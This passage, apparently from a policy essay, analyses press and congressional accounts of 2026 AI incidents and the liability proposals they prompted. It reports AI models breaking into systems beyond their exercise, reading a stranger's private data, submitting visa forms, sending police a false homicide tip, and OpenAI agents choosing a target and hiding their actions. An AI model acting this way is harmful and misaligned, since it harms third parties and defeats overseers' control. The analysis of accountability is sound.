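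In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case that Anthropic's first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's software kept the session running. The model then broke into a computer that it thought was part of the exercise and read one person's private information. A storyteller could truthfully reduce this case to an AI that tried to stop and was not allowed to, or to an AI that read a stranger's private data.

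The incidents in October were of a different kind. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on its website. An official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

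### Rogue models and missing safeguards

Journalists quickly shortened these accounts. The Associated Press headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) implies that OpenAI described its models as rogue, but OpenAI's statement does not use that word. CBS News also reported that the models "went rogue". Semafor wrote that "an agent went rogue", although Painter counted about 700. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stressed how much more such models can do when developers remove the safeguards.

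Coverage of Anthropic varied even more. Chan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, attributes to the company a claim it had denied. Claude had used a connection that people had left open. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, also attributed to Anthropic the claim that the models "managed to escape". Defense One (2026) was more accurate, describing models "inadvertently given access to the internet". The machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) mentions a misconfiguration but also warns of AI systems "escaping test environments", so a researcher who searches the monitor for escapes will count this incident. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a page on a news aggregator, misreported the visa forms incident as a model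 having "accessed government networks without authorization".

| Wording | Incident | Whom it points to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Going rogue" (Associated Press headline) | OpenAI | The models, which cannot pay | OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards and did not stop after an alert |
| Safeguards "removed" (Axios) | OpenAI | OpenAI | The models chose Hugging Face themselves |
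| "Broke out of its cage" (Chan) | Anthropic | Claude | The internet connection was open by mistake |
| "Inadvertently given access" (Defense One) | Anthropic | Anthropic and Irregular | One model continued after it knew the target was real |
| "Accessed government networks" (AiSeek) | Anthropic | Claude, as a hacker | The model filled in a public form |

Some of the articles gave the missing facts further down. In the Associated Press article, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing an AI as acting on its own, which he said takes pressure off the company. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told the same reporters that, as far as anyone could tell, the AI had done the hack "all by itself".

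Cools and Shea-Blymyer were both partly right. Cools went too far in saying that the AI had followed specific instructions, because OpenAI had told it to find and exploit weaknesses inside a test, not to attack another company. But Shea-Blymyer likened the test to telling a student to do bad things, locking the room and leaving for the weekend, and in that comparison the teacher would bear some responsibility.

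Other critics suspected that OpenAI was advertising. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, quoted John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, who recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had described an earlier model, GPT-2, as too dangerous to release. Thickstun thought that investors who hear that an AI is dangerous conclude that it is powerful. OpenAI may well have gained from the publicity. But Wilkins wrote in July, before the technical report and Painter's testimony, which make it hard to believe that OpenAI invented or greatly exaggerated what its agents did. Exaggerating a product's danger also helps future plaintiffs show that the company knew about the danger.

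Word choice matters most when it changes which facts a listener learns. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, participants blamed users much less when the AI chose to hack than when the users had told it to. The phrase "went rogue" describes only the AI's choice. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, human-like wording had almost no effect when the facts stayed the same. Someone who reads that models went rogue after OpenAI removed their safeguards has enough information to blame both the models and OpenAI.

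In court, the rogue story would help a developer less than critics fear. OpenAI both built and used the models, so it could not blame a careless customer. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, bars defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. Criminal law is different because many hacking offences require proof that a person meant to break in. If nobody at OpenAI did, a prosecutor might have no one to charge. Hallevy wanted to fill this gap by holding the machine itself guilty. The Hugging Face breach would support his argument far better than the Akashi robot, since these agents did choose a target and hide what they were doing.

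### The hearing on 30 September

Senators from both parties wrote to OpenAI in September to demand information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). On 30 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Liu reported that the hearing's main example was the Hugging Face breach. Hawley told the hearing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to attend. A spokesperson replied that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

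Calling the agents "rogue" did not protect OpenAI in the Senate debate. Hawley argued that AI agents are products, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it does serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". His examples, in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), were agents that "crash a hospital ER" or "shut down a bank". Neither had happened, and Hawley introduced both with "if". Booth had made a similar comparison in July, imagining the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid. These are fair hypotheticals, but one careless retelling could turn the transcript into a source for the claim that AI agents had shut down a hospital.

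Hawley had wanted this kind of law before the Hugging Face breach gave him a new example to support it. In 2025 he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over harm those systems cause. Hawley said then that it would let parents sue when AI products hurt their children. That October, his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) announced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Parents whose children had harmed themselves or died by suicide attended the press conference.

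Senators who heard the same testimony disagreed about how to respond. Two Republicans, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, emphasised competition with China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Ernst said. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried about losing ground to China, but Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Other Democrats wanted compulsory safety standards. The senators' parties and earlier opinions predict these responses much better than the anecdote does.

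Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, told senators at the hearing about a hacker who had used AI to try thousands of passwords at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. This incident supports different rules from the Hugging Face case because the wrongdoer was a person using AI rather than an AI acting alone, and the utility prevented the harm by taking ordinary care.

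The House had a similar debate over control. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and his co-sponsor Moran proposed a bill requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice. Semafor's report presents the bill as a response to the breach, but the sponsors introduced it in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the breach. Drafting usually takes longer than that, so they had probably started earlier. Lieu's office also cited a capability rather than an incident, namely the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

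### Who would pay under the proposals

At the hearing, Hawley said "if you break it, you pay for it" and called this a standard doctrine of American law. The principle is broader than ordinary negligence law, under which a person who breaks something without carelessness usually owes nothing. Strict liability for defective products is closer to it, though the plaintiff must still prove a defect. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, summarised Hawley's position as a call for product-liability standards.

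The bill Hawley described that week would require victims to prove more than the slogan suggests. It would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious known risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A victim could be worse off under the bill unless it leaves state negligence claims alone. Roll Call reported that Hawley had announced plans for the bill, and later that day *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it. Senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

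Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that negligence and product liability law might already apply to AI companies, and praised the common law as flexible. But he expected confusing case law and wanted Congress to consider strict liability when an AI agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The table shows how these rules, as their supporters described them, would apply to the breach that the senators kept citing.

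| Rule | Could Hugging Face recover from OpenAI? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Possibly | The law rarely covers purely financial loss |
| AI LEAD Act (failure to take reasonable care) | Possibly | Whether a model still under internal test is a product |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill (recklessness) | Possibly, as OpenAI was both maker and user | Proving that OpenAI knew of a serious risk; the June alert is the best evidence |
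| Strict liability as Ohm outlined it | Probably not | Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face may not be critical infrastructure |

The toughest rule a witness proposed at the hearing would therefore probably not have covered the hearing's main example. This shows that legislators can use a real incident to argue for a law that would not have applied to it, though it is no objection to the rule, which is meant for worse accidents.

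Critics of the AI LEAD Act object to its economic effects as well as its examples. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Whether this is right depends on how much companies would spend on precautions and lawsuits compared with the harm those measures would prevent, and a single breach provides little evidence about either.

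Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm. A third party is someone with no contract with the developer, like the guest in the hotel accident or Hugging Face in July. Third parties aren't bound by a developer's terms of service, which often limit what customers can claim, but they must show that the developer owed them a duty of care. The Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat published a plan for "catastrophic" AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The two proposals suit different anecdotes, since the harm to Hugging Face was real but far from catastrophic.

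Booth reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, wrote that the version the legislature first passed would have covered the OpenAI breach. He blamed lobbying for the change and added, "I'm glad OpenAI chose to disclose this crime." No court had found that OpenAI committed a crime.

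The first lawsuit Liu describes came from an advocacy group rather than from Hugging Face, whose chief executive had praised OpenAI for its help. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law on unauthorised access to computers. It asked the court to forbid such access in future and did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. Even if the group wins, the case may do little to clarify who should compensate a victim.

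### Liability instead of new rules

The Trump administration also favours liability, but as an alternative to regulation. Eastland reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 29 September AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding".

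A serious argument for this position is that regulators have to guess which accidents will happen, while courts deal with those that did, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for risks no regulator has thought of. But victims can sue only if they know about the harm and who caused it. Hugging Face did not know for days that OpenAI's models were responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed its intrusion, and could not have sued if Anthropic had kept quiet. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried at the hearing that companies may never report many such incidents.

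The administration seems to have accepted part of this objection. On 9 October, after hearing about the visa forms and other incidents from Anthropic, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. Their statement is better evidence of an anecdote's effect than anything in the Senate hearing, because they issued it the same day and cited Anthropic's disclosure. However, they had already set up the task force, and Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders had not explained how they would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported a week later that the force had begun its work.

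Such demands may also change what companies tell the public. Most of what legislators know about these breaches comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the likely defendants in any lawsuit. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Taken literally, this is a way of organising repairs and not an admission of legal fault, but a plaintiff's lawyer or a senator could easily leave out "as if" when quoting it. A company that expects this may publish less, unless the law requires disclosure and punishes companies more heavily for staying silent than for being candid.

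Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), Trahan plans to pursue her liability bill in 2027, and a group of House Democrats including Zoe Lofgren has asked five companies to report cases in which their AI did things its designers did not intend. Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules and could veto a bill. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome that opposition. If it does, researchers could study the members who opposed AI liability in 2026 and then voted for it, though they would have to separate the effect of the crisis from that of the election.

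### The Minab school

The missile strike on the girls' school in Minab is harder for a legislator to cite accurately, because accounts of AI's part in it kept changing. In March, entries in the OECD monitor attributed the strike to Palantir's Project Maven and then to an error by Claude. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that a human makes the final decision. By November, US officials cited in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

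The account changed from a machine that made a mistake to people who trusted a machine too much, which moves blame from the software's developers towards the officers who used it. This shift does not clear the developers. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a pace that left little time to check each one, and a developer that expects its customers to work at that speed may have a duty to design for it. Amodei and Palantir both have an interest in an account that stresses human decisions, though it may still be correct.

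The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and without them outsiders cannot establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how old the data were, who approved the strike, or which warnings reached that person. A lawmaker can accurately say that about 120 children died and that the military was using AI to choose targets, but the evidence does not show that the AI killed them.

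An older case shows how much such findings can change a story. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Pentagon first said the plane had been descending towards the ship. The Navy's own investigation, released within seven weeks, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing and that the crew had misread the situation under stress.

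Relatives of some of the victims sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), reasoning that Congress had not wanted tort law to govern combat. The court applied this reasoning to the manufacturers as well as the Navy. Families from Minab who sued Palantir or Anthropic in an American court would face the same obstacle, even if the Pentagon found the software at fault.
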